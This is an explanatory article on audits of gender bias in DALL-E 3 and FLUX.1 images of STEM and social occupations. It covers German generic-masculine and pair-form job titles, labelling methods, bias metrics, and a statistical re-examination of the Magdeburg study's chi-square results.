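# Gender bias in AI-generated images of STEM and non-STEM occupations: what audits of DALL-E and FLUX have found

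## Image generators, occupations and German job titles

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt "Generate a picture of a group of geologists" specifies an occupation but no gender, yet viewers will see most of the people in the resulting picture as either men or women. Researchers audit generators by sending them a planned set of prompts and counting the apparent men and women in the images. They call the result gender bias when the count differs from a baseline, such as an even split or the gender makeup of the actual workforce.

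Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) used the geologists prompt in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, an audit at the University of Magdeburg. They tested two generators, DALL-E 3 from the American company OpenAI and FLUX.1 from the German company Black Forest Labs, on 50 scientific and technical occupations and 20 educational and social ones. They wrote each request in English and in two German forms because German job titles, unlike most English ones, usually have a grammatical gender.

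### From prompt to picture

A generator's work has four stages, and an unstated gender can be settled at any of them.

To train an image generator, developers collect captioned pictures and adjust the model until the pictures it produces fit the captions. DALL-E 3's training pairs came from publicly available and licensed sources, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). If most pictures captioned "geologist" show men, a model that has learned the pairing well will mostly draw men for that word, even without instructions to do so.

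The captions used to train an image generator matter too. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, found that captions from the internet leave out a lot and are often wrong. They trained a second model to write new ones, then trained DALL-E 3 on a mixture of 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. They warn that habits of the captioning model can become biases of the image generator. Their examples, letter case and caption length, are harmless, but the same reasoning should apply to descriptions of people. If a photograph of a man with a rock hammer were captioned "a geologist examining a rock", the generator would learn something about what geologists look like, whereas from "a man examining a rock" it would learn something about the word "man".

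Developers also remove some images before training, and filters unrelated to occupation can change how many images of women a model learns from. OpenAI filtered out explicit sexual and violent material, and images of women made up a disproportionate share of what the sexual-content filters caught. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broadest filters and added more specific ones, which it credits with reducing the model's bias against generating images of women.

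In the second stage, a user sends a prompt and a text encoder converts its words into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the words in their context. DALL-E 3 uses an encoder called T5. The vectors reflect how people use words in writing, so the vector for "geologists" may be associated with men before the model generates an image. Other words in the prompt can also influence details that the user leaves unspecified. OpenAI gives the example of a concert scene with a male guitarist and a female violinist whose ethnicity was not specified. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist also looked Asian, but when it described him as African, her appearance did not change to match. Mentioning a helmet or a nursery could plausibly influence gender in the same way.

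The generator then makes the picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, using the encoded prompt to guide each step. *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this process for FLUX.1, where a decoder renders the final image. To save computation, the generator works on a compressed version of the picture. In their experiments, Betker and colleagues compressed images of 256 by 256 pixels into grids of 32 by 32 points.

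The generator draws a sample from a learned distribution *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of a picture *x* given the encoded prompt *c*. When *c* leaves gender open, the distribution includes pictures of both men and women, and the starting noise determines which appears, so the result can differ between runs. An audit's female share (women as a percentage of the people whose gender the raters labelled) is therefore an estimate of a probability. Böckling and colleagues generated one picture per prompt, which is a single draw from that prompt's distribution.

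That probability can differ from the share of women in the training pictures. OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 could repeatedly return very similar pictures for the same vague prompt. Many generators also use a setting called guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely but usually reduces variety. A model trained on pictures of geologists in which 70% are men might therefore generate pictures in which 90% are men.

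In the fourth stage, the provider tunes the model further or adds other steps around it. When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL-E 3 with a small group of users, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female. ChatGPT rewrites a user's prompt before DALL-E 3 receives it, and OpenAI responded by tuning this rewriting to specify more varied people. Separate classifiers check the prompts and the finished images and can block either. The safeguards in ChatGPT and in the programming interface (API) sometimes differ, so the same prompt can produce different images in each.

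The female default in that trial applies across everything its users requested, so a model can have that default and still generate more men than women for the word "engineer".

Black Forest Labs has published much less about this stage. Black Forest Labs (2024) states that it tuned FLUX.1 to keep the full variety of pictures the model learned in its first training. The model page for a downloadable version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, warns that the model might amplify existing societal biases. Anyone who runs such a version on their own computer gets the tuned model without any filters or rewriting that a provider might add.

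### DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 3 in October 2023. Most people used it through ChatGPT, and developers could send it prompts through the API. It is a diffusion model, which learned to make pictures by reversing the gradual addition of noise. OpenAI (2025) contrasts DALL-E, as a diffusion model, with the newer image generation in GPT-4o, which is autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Böckling and colleagues describe DALL-E as a transformer-based model and cite a 2021 paper on the first DALL-E, which worked differently. This error does not affect the counts of men and women, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to explain those counts from the architecture.

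FLUX.1 appeared on 1 August 2024. The team behind it had earlier worked on Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. Black Forest Labs released three versions:

- FLUX.1 [pro], the strongest, which users could reach only through an API or partner services.
- FLUX.1 [dev], derived from [pro]. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are open for download for non-commercial use.
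- FLUX.1 [schnell] (German for "fast"), with downloadable weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The public versions of FLUX.1 have 12 billion parameters and use transformer blocks. Black Forest Labs trained them with flow matching, in which the model learns what direction to move a noisy image to turn it into a clean one. Diffusion is a special case of this method. Böckling and colleagues don't specify which version of FLUX.1 they used.

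A larger problem is that the paper describes FLUX.1 as specifically trained to reflect the nuances of German grammar, and has an unfilled placeholder where the developer's name should be. The developer, Black Forest Labs, mentions no German training in its launch announcement. Microsoft's *FLUX1.1 [pro]* catalogue entry, for a slightly later version, lists English as the supported language. Black Forest Labs' documentation includes a guide to prompting in other languages, but it is for FLUX.2, the next generation. So if FLUX.1 generates different people for German and English prompts, deliberate training on German grammar is a poor first guess at the reason.

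Neither model is current. In March 2025 OpenAI released image generation built into GPT-4o, which its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes as a new and significantly more capable approach than the DALL-E 3 series. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for developer access to DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* confirmed that the API was gone and said DALL-E would end inside ChatGPT on 30 August 2026. Notebookcheck named ChatGPT Images, the app's built-in image feature, as the replacement. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* announced a later version for all ChatGPT users, and by November OpenAI was directing developers to models numbered 2.6.

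On that schedule, OpenAI no longer offers DALL-E 3 in December 2026. Because the company never released the weights, outsiders then cannot repeat the old audits on the same model.

FLUX.1 is easier to go back to. Black Forest Labs retired the original [pro] version from its API on 31 October 2025, according to its *Release Notes*. In mid-2026 the company still sold the successor, FLUX1.1 [pro], at four US cents a picture, under the heading "Previous Generation". The [dev] weights remained available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the company's page showed 619,718 downloads in a single month. Copies of those weights keep working whatever the company sells. Its newer lines are FLUX.2, from November 2025, and FLUX 3, from July 2026. Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* list FLUX 3.1 Image on 3 December 2026.

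### STEM jobs and the people who hold them

STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Every definition includes geologists, programmers and mechanical engineers, but only some include doctors, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. This is one reason to check which occupations each study lists before comparing percentages across studies.

"Non-STEM" is an even looser term. In labour statistics it usually means every job outside STEM, from bricklaying to law, but Böckling and colleagues use it only for their 20 educational and social occupations.

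For the United States, they report that women hold about 34% of STEM jobs and 52% of non-STEM jobs, citing a 2021 publication of the National Science Foundation, which compiles federal statistics on the scientific workforce. The 52% figure is little help in judging pictures of care assistants because it averages all non-STEM occupations, including many where most workers are men.

Böckling and colleagues put women at 16.2% of the German STEM workforce, citing a 2024 report by Maike Haag and Axel Plünnecke for the Association of German Engineers (VDI). Its title refers to the regional labour market in engineering occupations, so the percentage may describe engineers and not STEM as a whole. In the text, they say that women predominate in German social occupations but give no percentage, so there is no precise workforce baseline for their pictures of teachers and social workers.

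Whether a generator underrepresents women depends on the baseline. Suppose women make up 25% of the people in its STEM images. That share is far below an even split and also below the American workforce figure of 34%, but it is above the German figure of 16.2%. Amplification means that the generated imbalance is larger than the real one and in the same direction, so only a comparison with the workforce can show it. The same images would amplify the American imbalance and understate the German one.

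### German job titles

In German, almost every noun for a person has a grammatical gender, and most job titles come in a masculine and a feminine version. A male geologist is a "Geologe" and a female one a "Geologin". In the plural they are "Geologen" and "Geologinnen".

German speakers traditionally use the generic masculine for mixed groups, so "eine Gruppe von Geologen" can mean either a group of geologists of any gender or a group of men, and the grammar doesn't show which. Böckling and colleagues cite several psychological and linguistic studies in which readers tended to understand such words as referring to men. A generator trained on human writing could easily pick up the same tendency.

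The pair form names both men and women, as in "Geologen und Geologinnen". Its supporters want women to be visible in the language of work, and there is some evidence that the wording affects people. Böckling and colleagues cite a study by Dries Vervecken and Bettina Hannover (2015) in which children saw stereotypically male jobs as more accessible when the description used the pair form. As a prompt in the Magdeburg audit, the pair form includes a word for female geologists, so a picture of men alone would not match it, though it could match the other two prompts, the generic masculine and the English "geologists".

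A newer spelling, the gender star, puts an asterisk between the stem and the feminine ending, as in "Jurist*in" for a legal professional. Writers mean it to include everyone, including people who are neither men nor women. The Magdeburg prompts do not include it, but the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) reports on an audit that tested it.

German prompts can also specify women only by using feminine job titles. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) includes prompts with titles such as "Zahnarzthelferin", a female dental assistant.

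English has a few gendered pairs of job titles, such as "actor" and "actress", but "geologist", "engineer" and "teacher" have one form each. A translator would normally render both "Geologen" and "Geologen und Geologinnen" as "geologists", unless they added "male and female". The English prompt is therefore grammatically neutral, but it can still carry gender associations. Böckling and colleagues note that English speakers tend to connect "doctor" with male pronouns and "nurse" with female ones.

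## How an audit turns pictures into a count of men and women

To audit a generator, researchers choose occupations, write prompts, generate pictures and label the people in them. They then compare the share of women with a baseline and test whether the difference could be due to chance. The choices at each step affect the result, so two careful audits of the same generator can produce quite different figures.

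### Occupations and prompts

The overall female share depends heavily on which occupations an audit includes. An audit of mostly engineering jobs will usually find more men than an audit of mostly care jobs, even with the same generator. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), an audit of four versions of Stable Diffusion, used ten historically male and ten historically female occupations. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) used only five: CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. Researchers often pick jobs like these because people hold strong stereotypes about them, so the results probably overstate the imbalance across all jobs.

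Choosing occupations after seeing some results is riskier. Gupta and Brown also ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on the five occupations they say Stable Diffusion had stereotyped most. A second generator would tend to look fairer than Stable Diffusion on that list even if it were equally biased overall.

A prompt can specify a portrait, a scene or a group. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* introduced MAGBIG, a reusable set of prompts covering 150 occupations. Its prompts specify portraits so that little besides the job title can influence the result. Raza and colleagues' prompts add a setting, as in "A CEO in an office", and the office may have gender associations too. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tried phrases such as "one person" and "a person" in Stable Diffusion and found markedly different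 gender shares, even though the prompts mean the same thing.

Results for pictures of one person don't necessarily carry over to pictures of several people. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) cites a test by Wan and Chang in which DALL-E 3 drew two people with contrasting social identities. More than 74% of the pictures showed gender stereotypes about occupations, even though the model could go against the stereotype when it drew one person.

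Pictures of groups also make counting harder. If one picture shows twelve men and another shows one man and two women, pooling everyone gives 2 women out of 15 people, or 13%, but averaging the two pictures' shares gives 33%. Böckling and colleagues, who prompted for groups in the Magdeburg audit, pooled the people, so crowded pictures count for more in their results.

### Labelling by people

The people in generated pictures have no gender identity, so a label can only record perceived gender. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) interpret their labels this way in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, as a measure of how a generator encodes gender visually.

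Some pictures can't be labelled. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, had two people label 6,000 pictures from three generators. On average, 12.48% were unusable, for example because they showed nobody, showed several people or hid the face. Wei and colleagues replaced pictures without a visible face, most often for prompts about fear, because several generators drew people covering their faces with their hands. Discarding pictures can shift the female share if it removes one gender more often than the other. If a generator put surgical masks on male surgeons more often than on female ones, an audit of visible faces would count too few men.

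The three authors of the Magdeburg audit labelled every picture themselves, as male, female or unknown. Their intraclass correlation was about 0.93 for a single rater. This statistic is roughly the proportion of the variation in ratings that comes from the pictures and not from differences between raters. Raza and colleagues had at least two of their four annotators label each picture and report a kappa of 0.82 for gender. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

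kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed on 91% of the pictures. Lyu and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.86.

These scores are high, but they measure only how consistently the raters read the pictures. Böckling and colleagues attribute the agreement in their study mainly to stereotyped images. DALL-E 3 gave women skirts, long hair and high heels, and gave men beards and suits. FLUX.1 drew more varied people, and the raters disagreed more often. Cruder stereotypes could therefore raise an audit's reliability score. The count could also be wrong, because raters who rely on such cues may label a woman with short hair and a hard hat as a man.

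An audit with only two labels can't record people who look non-binary or androgynous as such. The Magdeburg raters' "unknown" category helps a little, but it combines people who have both male and female features with people hidden by helmets. The raters attributed the mixed features to errors in image generation, which is plausible but hard to check from the pictures.

### Labelling by software

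Large audits use classifiers to label gender. The most common in these studies is FairFace, trained on photographs balanced by race, gender and age. Another, DeepFace, is a software package for face analysis trained mainly on real photographs. Both normally find a face and then assign it the more likely of two genders.

FairFace has done reasonably well in checks on generated pictures. In the MAGBIG study, it agreed with human labels on 93.2% of 250 generated pictures, compared with 97.3% accuracy on real photographs of people who had stated their gender. Lyu and colleagues found that it labelled 98.7% of men correctly but only 88.3% of women. All seven tools they tested were less accurate for women.

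Evidence on DeepFace's accuracy is mixed. A human check in *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found only minor discrepancies, which the paper attributed mainly to DeepFace. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger problem. The researchers prompted two versions of Stable Diffusion for either a man or a woman, cropped the pictures to the face and compared each label with the prompt. When the prompt gave no other description, DeepFace correctly labelled only 51.1% of the women from version 2.1 and 76.5% of those from version 3.5, but nearly all of the men. FairFace correctly labelled at least 96.8% of both the men and the women. DeepFace's accuracy fell to 9.7% on version 3.5's pictures of "unhappy" women, whom the model tended to draw older and without make-up.

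Teo and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If *p* is the true female share, *a* the proportion of women labelled correctly and *b* the proportion of men labelled correctly, the expected measured share is:

measured share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

The first term counts women labelled correctly, and the second counts men mislabelled as women. The table applies the formula to accuracy rates for FairFace (from Lyu and colleagues) and DeepFace (from Doh and colleagues).

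| True female share | Measured by FairFace | Measured by DeepFace (Stable Diffusion 3.5) | Measured by DeepFace (Stable Diffusion 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 38% | 26% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% | 46% |

DeepFace's errors barely change the count for jobs that the generator draws as mostly male, but they cause it to undercount women substantially in jobs drawn as mostly female. In the worst case, DeepFace would count more men than women among nurses even if 90% of the pictures showed women.

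Gupta and Brown used DeepFace on 8,000 Stable Diffusion pictures and measured 23.6% women. One of them checked 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. At the worse of Doh and colleagues' two sets of error rates, the reviewer should have found about eleven errors, so those rates are unlikely. At the better rates, about four errors would be expected, which is compatible with the two found, and the true share of women would be 31%. Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain away the male majority. They are probably right that most of the pictures show men, but the size of that majority is less certain.

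They also report finding a face in every picture, but they had turned off the DeepFace setting that rejects pictures without one. Lyu and colleagues found many unusable pictures, so some of the labels may have been assigned to pictures with no visible face.

### From labels to a bias score

The simplest measure is the female share:

female share = women / (women + men) × 100

People whom the raters could not label don't belong in the total used to calculate each gender's share. Böckling and colleagues sometimes include them, which in one case lowers the share from 57% to 53%.

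An average female share can hide large biases. Suppose a generator draws engineers as 10% women and nurses as 90% women. The average is 50%, which looks perfectly balanced. MAGBIG's creators found that averages of this kind came out near zero bias for almost every generator and left them out as misleading. They used the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which measures each prompt's distance from an even split before averaging:

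MAD = (1/*N*) × Σ |*f* − 0.5|

Here *N* is the number of prompts and *f* is each prompt's female share as a fraction. The engineers and the nurses are each 0.4 away from one half, so MAD is 0.4 out of a maximum of 0.5. MAD does not show the direction of the bias, so a generator that drew both jobs as 10% women would also score 0.4.

The amplification gap, which Gupta and Brown use, compares each occupation with the people who actually do the job:

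amplification gap = generated female share − workforce female share

The name is slightly misleading, because a negative gap means amplification only when most of the workforce is male. Women are 87% of registered nurses in the United States, so a generator that drew nurses as 65% women would have a gap of −22 percentage points. It would underrepresent women but shrink the real imbalance, which is the opposite of amplification.

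Other scores are often MAD on a different scale. Lyu and colleagues' bias score is twice MAD, and Gupta and Brown's stereotype score is MAD times 100. Converted to MAD, the occupation results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are about 0.43 in Lyu and colleagues' data and 0.29 in Gupta and Brown's. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), a German study based on the MAGBIG prompts, reports 0.38 for the same model. Since the model is the same, the differences must come from the occupations, prompts, generation settings, labelling and number of pictures.

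### Which baseline?

MAD treats an even split as the ideal. The case for MAGBIG's choice is that people use these generators all over the world, so no single country's workforce is an obvious standard, and a prompt that leaves gender open gives no reason to prefer men or women. The study acknowledges that no single reference distribution is "correct" and that some applications need one other than an even split.

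The main objection to measuring bias against an even split is that the real workforce may be far from even. Women are about 4% of American construction labourers, so a generator that matched this figure would have a MAD of 0.46 for that job, close to the maximum. A generator that drew half of all nurses as men would have a MAD of zero, the best possible score, even though most nurses are women.

Gupta and Brown prefer the national workforce as a baseline because it reveals errors of this second kind. But it treats existing inequality as the target, which is an odd standard for a careers brochure meant to attract more women. It is also hard to apply when a prompt covers several occupations. In American statistics, women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, and the prompt "cleaner" could mean either. Gupta and Brown use a weighted average of 46%. A generator that drew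 40% women would be close to that average, but well above the figure for janitors and far below the one for maids. The 48% figure for "scientist" similarly combines physicists, at about 20% women, with psychologists, at about 75%.

A third possible baseline is the model's training data. Only this baseline can show whether a model copies the skew in its training pictures or makes it worse. But the auditor needs access to the captioned pictures, and OpenAI has described only the general kinds of source it used for DALL-E 3. Even with access, the auditor would have to decide whether a picture captioned "female engineer" is a fair comparison for a prompt that says only "engineer". A model that accurately copied a collection skewed toward men would also pass this test while still showing its users mostly men.

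Outside researchers auditing DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 therefore have only two baselines, an equal split of men and women and workforce figures. The most useful audits publish the female share for each occupation because readers can then apply whichever baseline suits their purpose, which they can't do with a single MAD score.

### How many pictures are enough?

Each picture is a random draw, so a small sample can miss the true share of men or women by a lot. Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures for each occupation and model, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way when the true share is near one half. With Raza and colleagues' ten pictures, the margin is about 31 points.

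These errors partly cancel out in an average across many occupations. One picture per prompt, as in the Magdeburg audit, can therefore give a reasonable estimate for 50 occupations together, but it gives very little information about geologists alone.

With MAD they don't cancel, because every deviation counts as positive. Imagine a perfectly fair generator that flips a coin for each picture and makes four pictures per prompt. There are 16 equally likely sequences of men and women:

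- 2 sequences show only one gender, a deviation of 0.5.
- 8 sequences split three to one, a deviation of 0.25.
- 6 sequences split evenly, a deviation of 0.

The expected MAD is (2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 + 6 × 0) / 16, or about 0.19, even though this generator has no bias. For larger samples, the expected MAD of an unbiased generator is approximately 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of pictures. It is about 0.12 with ten pictures, 0.09 with 20 and 0.04 with 100.

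This effect barely changes the MAD of a strongly biased generator. If a generator drew women 90% of the time, its expected MAD with four pictures would be 0.402, compared with a true value of 0.4. Small samples therefore make fair generators look biased and make the difference between fair and unfair generators look smaller than it is.

Some audits deal with this by including a "random" baseline, which has to match the sample size. MAGBIG describes its baseline as 100 coin flips but, according to its appendix, drew values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. That gives a MAD of about 0.08, twice the correct floor, and makes the generators it tested look slightly better than they should. Klassert and colleagues used the same distribution with only four pictures per prompt, which makes the baseline far too strict. They conclude that no model reached it, yet DALL-E 3's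 MAD of 0.195 is almost exactly what a fair coin would produce. The comparison is approximate because they dropped pictures without visible faces, which raises the floor, and included some group pictures, which may lower it. Still, their score is weak evidence that DALL-E 3 is biased.

The same problem affects measurements of how much wording matters. Gupta and Brown compared five wordings, with 20 pictures for each, and found that the male share typically varied by 10 to 13 points between them. For an occupation with an even split, chance alone would produce about 11 points of variation, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is probably noise.

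### Testing for chance

Böckling and colleagues and Gupta and Brown use a chi-square test to compare two sets of counts, such as the numbers of men and women drawn for two wordings of a prompt. The test estimates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear if the wording had no effect. Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests, so small differences in their results deserve little weight.

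A chi-square test assumes that every observation is independent. Böckling and colleagues applied it to individual people, but people in the same picture come from the same prompt and the same starting noise. In Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's examples, people in one picture tended to look alike unless the researchers intervened. If *m* people appear in each picture and the correlation between their genders is *r*, the sample is worth only:

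effective number of people = total people / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 50 pictures of ten people each and a within-picture correlation of 0.2, the 500 people provide about as much information as 179 independent ones, so a result that looks clearly significant for 500 might not be for 179. If prompt rewriting instead made the generator mix men and women within every picture, the correlation would be negative and the ordinary test would understate the significance. An auditor can avoid both errors by generating several pictures per prompt and treating each picture, rather than each person, as the unit of analysis.

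When there is no real difference, about one in twenty tests will still pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so running many tests produces false positives. Gupta and Brown adjusted for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. Nine of their ten tests remained significant. Because a large enough sample can make even a minor difference statistically significant, the nine included the comparison with GPT-image-1, where the measured effect was small by the usual conventions.

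## The Magdeburg audit: 50 STEM and 20 social occupations in DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1

Many earlier audits covered one profession each, such as cardiologists or pharmacists. If a generator draws mostly male cardiologists, an audit of cardiologists alone can't show whether this is because of the job or because the generator draws mostly men for any job. Böckling and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding 20 educational and social occupations to their 50 STEM ones. A generator that draws mostly men for any job should draw more men than women as care assistants too, whereas one that follows occupational stereotypes should draw more women.

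With English prompts, both generators produced stereotypical images. Women made up 28% of the people in DALL-E 3's images of STEM occupations and 57% in its images of social occupations. For FLUX.1, the figures were 26% and 64%. The German prompts gave less consistent results, and the paper's claims about them need more checking.

### Prompts, pictures and labels

Every prompt began "Generate a picture of a group of..." or the German equivalent and ended with an occupation. Each occupation appeared in the German generic masculine, the German pair form and English, making 150 STEM prompts and 60 social ones. Each generator produced one picture per prompt, for a total of 420. The prompts mentioned no place, activity or personal characteristics, so only the job title and its grammar could influence who appeared in the pictures.

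In the examples the paper prints, the pair form differs slightly between the two job groups. The STEM example joins the two nouns with "und" ("Geologen und Geologinnen", geologists), while the social example uses a slash ("Betreuungsassistenten / Betreuungsassistentinnen", care assistants). Readers would understand both as naming men and women, but an image generator might treat them differently. If all the prompts followed these examples, the use of "und" or a slash could explain part of any difference between STEM and social jobs under the pair form.

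Generating one picture per prompt let the researchers cover many occupations with few images, but it reveals little about any single occupation. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) instead used 200 pictures per prompt from each of five models, across 3,217 prompts.

The paper describes labelling each image as male, female or unknown, but its totals are clearly counts of people. It doesn't explain whether the three authors' labels were combined by majority vote or in some other way. The authors agreed closely, so the method probably affected few labels.

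It is more puzzling that the STEM totals contain only one person classed as unknown among more than 1,850, since the authors mention surgical masks, space helmets, figures seen from behind and even animals in place of humans. They must have either given most of the hidden people a gender or left them out of the count. If they guessed that an astronaut in a closed helmet was a man, the audit would overstate the share of men in the images.

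Böckling and colleagues chose DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 because both accept German prompts, which they thought would avoid the shifts in meaning that translation can cause. This reasoning is flawed for DALL-E 3, because Klassert and colleagues, who also tested the model in German, report that its automatic prompt rewriting turns German prompts into English. The Magdeburg paper doesn't say whether the team used ChatGPT or the API, and it reproduces no rewritten prompts, so nobody can check which words reached the image model. It also states that Midjourney and Stability AI's models don't support German. But Klassert and colleagues got pictures from Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with German prompts, though this doesn't show that the models understood German well.

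### The counts

The table gives the number of women and men in each part of the audit. The shares exclude people whom the raters could not label. The gap is the female share in social jobs minus the female share in STEM jobs, in percentage points.

| Generator and wording | STEM: women / men | STEM: female share | Social: women / men | Social: female share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, generic masculine | 128 / 325 | 28.3% | 41 / 46 | 47.1% | 18.9 |
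| DALL-E 3, pair form | 173 / 293 | 37.1% | 42 / 50 | 45.7% | 8.5 |
| DALL-E 3, English | 121 / 312 | 27.9% | 49 / 37 | 57.0% | 29.0 |
| FLUX.1, generic masculine | 25 / 120 | 17.2% | 35 / 52 | 40.2% | 23.0 |
| FLUX.1, pair form | 99 / 111 | 47.1% | 101 / 45 | 69.2% | 22.0 |
| FLUX.1, English | 38 / 108 | 26.0% | 54 / 30 | 64.3% | 38.3 |

The paper reports 53.3% for DALL-E 3's social jobs in English, counting six people of unknown gender in the total. With that figure, the gap would be 25.3 points. The other two people of unknown gender, one in DALL-E 3's social pictures and one in FLUX.1's STEM pictures, make almost no difference.

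For both generators, men outnumber women in all six STEM rows, and the female share is higher for social jobs in every row. But the generic masculine also produced slightly more men than women in social jobs, which the stereotype alone does not explain.

The gap between STEM and social jobs is largest in English for both generators. The generic masculine gave a smaller gap because it produced fewer women than English did in the social jobs. The pair form gave a smaller gap because it produced more women than English did in the STEM jobs, by 9 points in DALL-E 3 and 21 in FLUX.1. The gap ranges from 8.5 to 38.3 points, so any figure from this audit should be quoted with the prompt wording.

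For STEM occupations, the share of women varies more with the prompt's wording in FLUX.1's pictures than in DALL-E 3's. It ranges from 17% to 47% in FLUX.1 and from 28% to 37% in DALL-E 3. The shares are nearly the same only when the three wordings are combined, at 32.3% for FLUX.1 and 31.2% for DALL-E 3.

Group size also varies widely. DALL-E 3 drew about nine labelled people per STEM picture and between four and five per social picture. FLUX.1 drew about three per STEM picture when the prompt used the generic masculine or English. FLUX.1's 17.2% represents 25 women out of 145 people across 50 pictures, so at least 25 of the pictures contained nobody whom the raters labelled a woman. With the English prompts, the raters labelled 38 people as women, so at least 12 pictures had none.

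The paper doesn't give counts for individual pictures or occupations, so readers can't tell whether DALL-E 3's 128 women are spread across most of the generic masculine pictures or concentrated in a few crowded ones, perhaps of biologists and laboratory staff. The difference would matter to someone who wants a picture of engineers.

### Added women in the pair form

The female share in FLUX.1's STEM pictures rose from 17.2% with the generic masculine to 47.1% with the pair form. Most of this change came from extra people in the pictures, as the number of women rose from 25 to 99 while the number of men fell only from 120 to 111.

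The average group across 50 pictures went from 2.4 men and 0.5 women to 2.2 men and 2.0 women. Adding the women while keeping all 120 men would have raised the female share to 45.2%, whereas removing the nine men without adding any women would have raised it to 18.4%.

The same thing happened in FLUX.1's social pictures, which gained 66 women and lost seven men. The average group grew from about four people to about seven. A plausible explanation is that the generator draws a separate set of people for each noun. The audit can't confirm this because none of its prompts names two groups without also changing the gender. If FLUX.1 also drew larger groups for two masculine nouns, such as "Geologen und Physiker" (geologists and physicists), the second noun would be enough to explain the growth.

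In DALL-E 3, by contrast, the pair form added 45 women to the STEM pictures and removed 32 men, so the groups stayed about the same size and women mostly replaced men. It barely changed the social pictures, adding one woman and four men.

Both kinds of change help a designer who wants women to be visible in a picture of engineers. But a higher female share does not necessarily mean a weaker male default. With FLUX.1, the pair form produced about as many male geologists, programmers and so on as before, and added women beside them.

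In DALL-E 3's STEM images, the generic masculine produced 0.39 women for every man and the pair form produced 0.59, an odds ratio of 1.5. In FLUX.1's, the figures were 0.21 and 0.89, an odds ratio of 4.3.

### Do the significance tests hold up?

Böckling and colleagues report eight chi-square tests, each comparing the pair form with one of the other wordings. All four tests for STEM jobs are significant, as is the comparison with the generic masculine for FLUX.1's social jobs. These five results would stay significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. A bigger problem is that the tests treat people in the same picture as independent. A rough correction is to divide each chi-square by the design effect, the same factor that reduces the effective number of people. The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the average number of people per picture and ρ (rho)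 is the correlation between their genders.

In DALL-E 3's STEM pictures, *m* is about 9, so an assumed ρ of 0.2 gives a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6. The paper reports a chi-square of 7.82 for the generic masculine against the pair form. Dividing that by 2.6 gives about 3.0, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the result is no longer significant.

In FLUX.1's STEM pictures, *m* is only about 3.6, so the design effect is 1 + 2.6 × 0.2 = 1.52. Dividing the chi-square of 33.74 by 1.52 gives about 22, which is still far above the threshold.

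The next table repeats the calculation for all eight tests. The "recomputed" column is calculated from the published counts of women and men, and the last column is the paper's own value divided by the design effect.

| Comparison | People per picture | Reported chi-square | Recomputed | Corrected, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, STEM: generic masculine and pair form | 9.2 | 7.82 | 8.20 | 3.0 |
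| DALL-E 3, STEM: English and pair form | 9.0 | 7.12 | 8.59 | 2.7 |
| FLUX.1, STEM: generic masculine and pair form | 3.6 | 33.74 | 33.74 | 22.2 |
| FLUX.1, STEM: English and pair form | 3.6 | 16.22 | 16.22 | 10.7 |
| DALL-E 3, social: generic masculine and pair form | 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| DALL-E 3, social: English and pair form | 4.5 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.3 |
| FLUX.1, social: generic masculine and pair form | 5.8 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 9.6 |
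| FLUX.1, social: English and pair form | 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

All three significant results for FLUX.1 survive the correction, and both for DALL-E 3 disappear.

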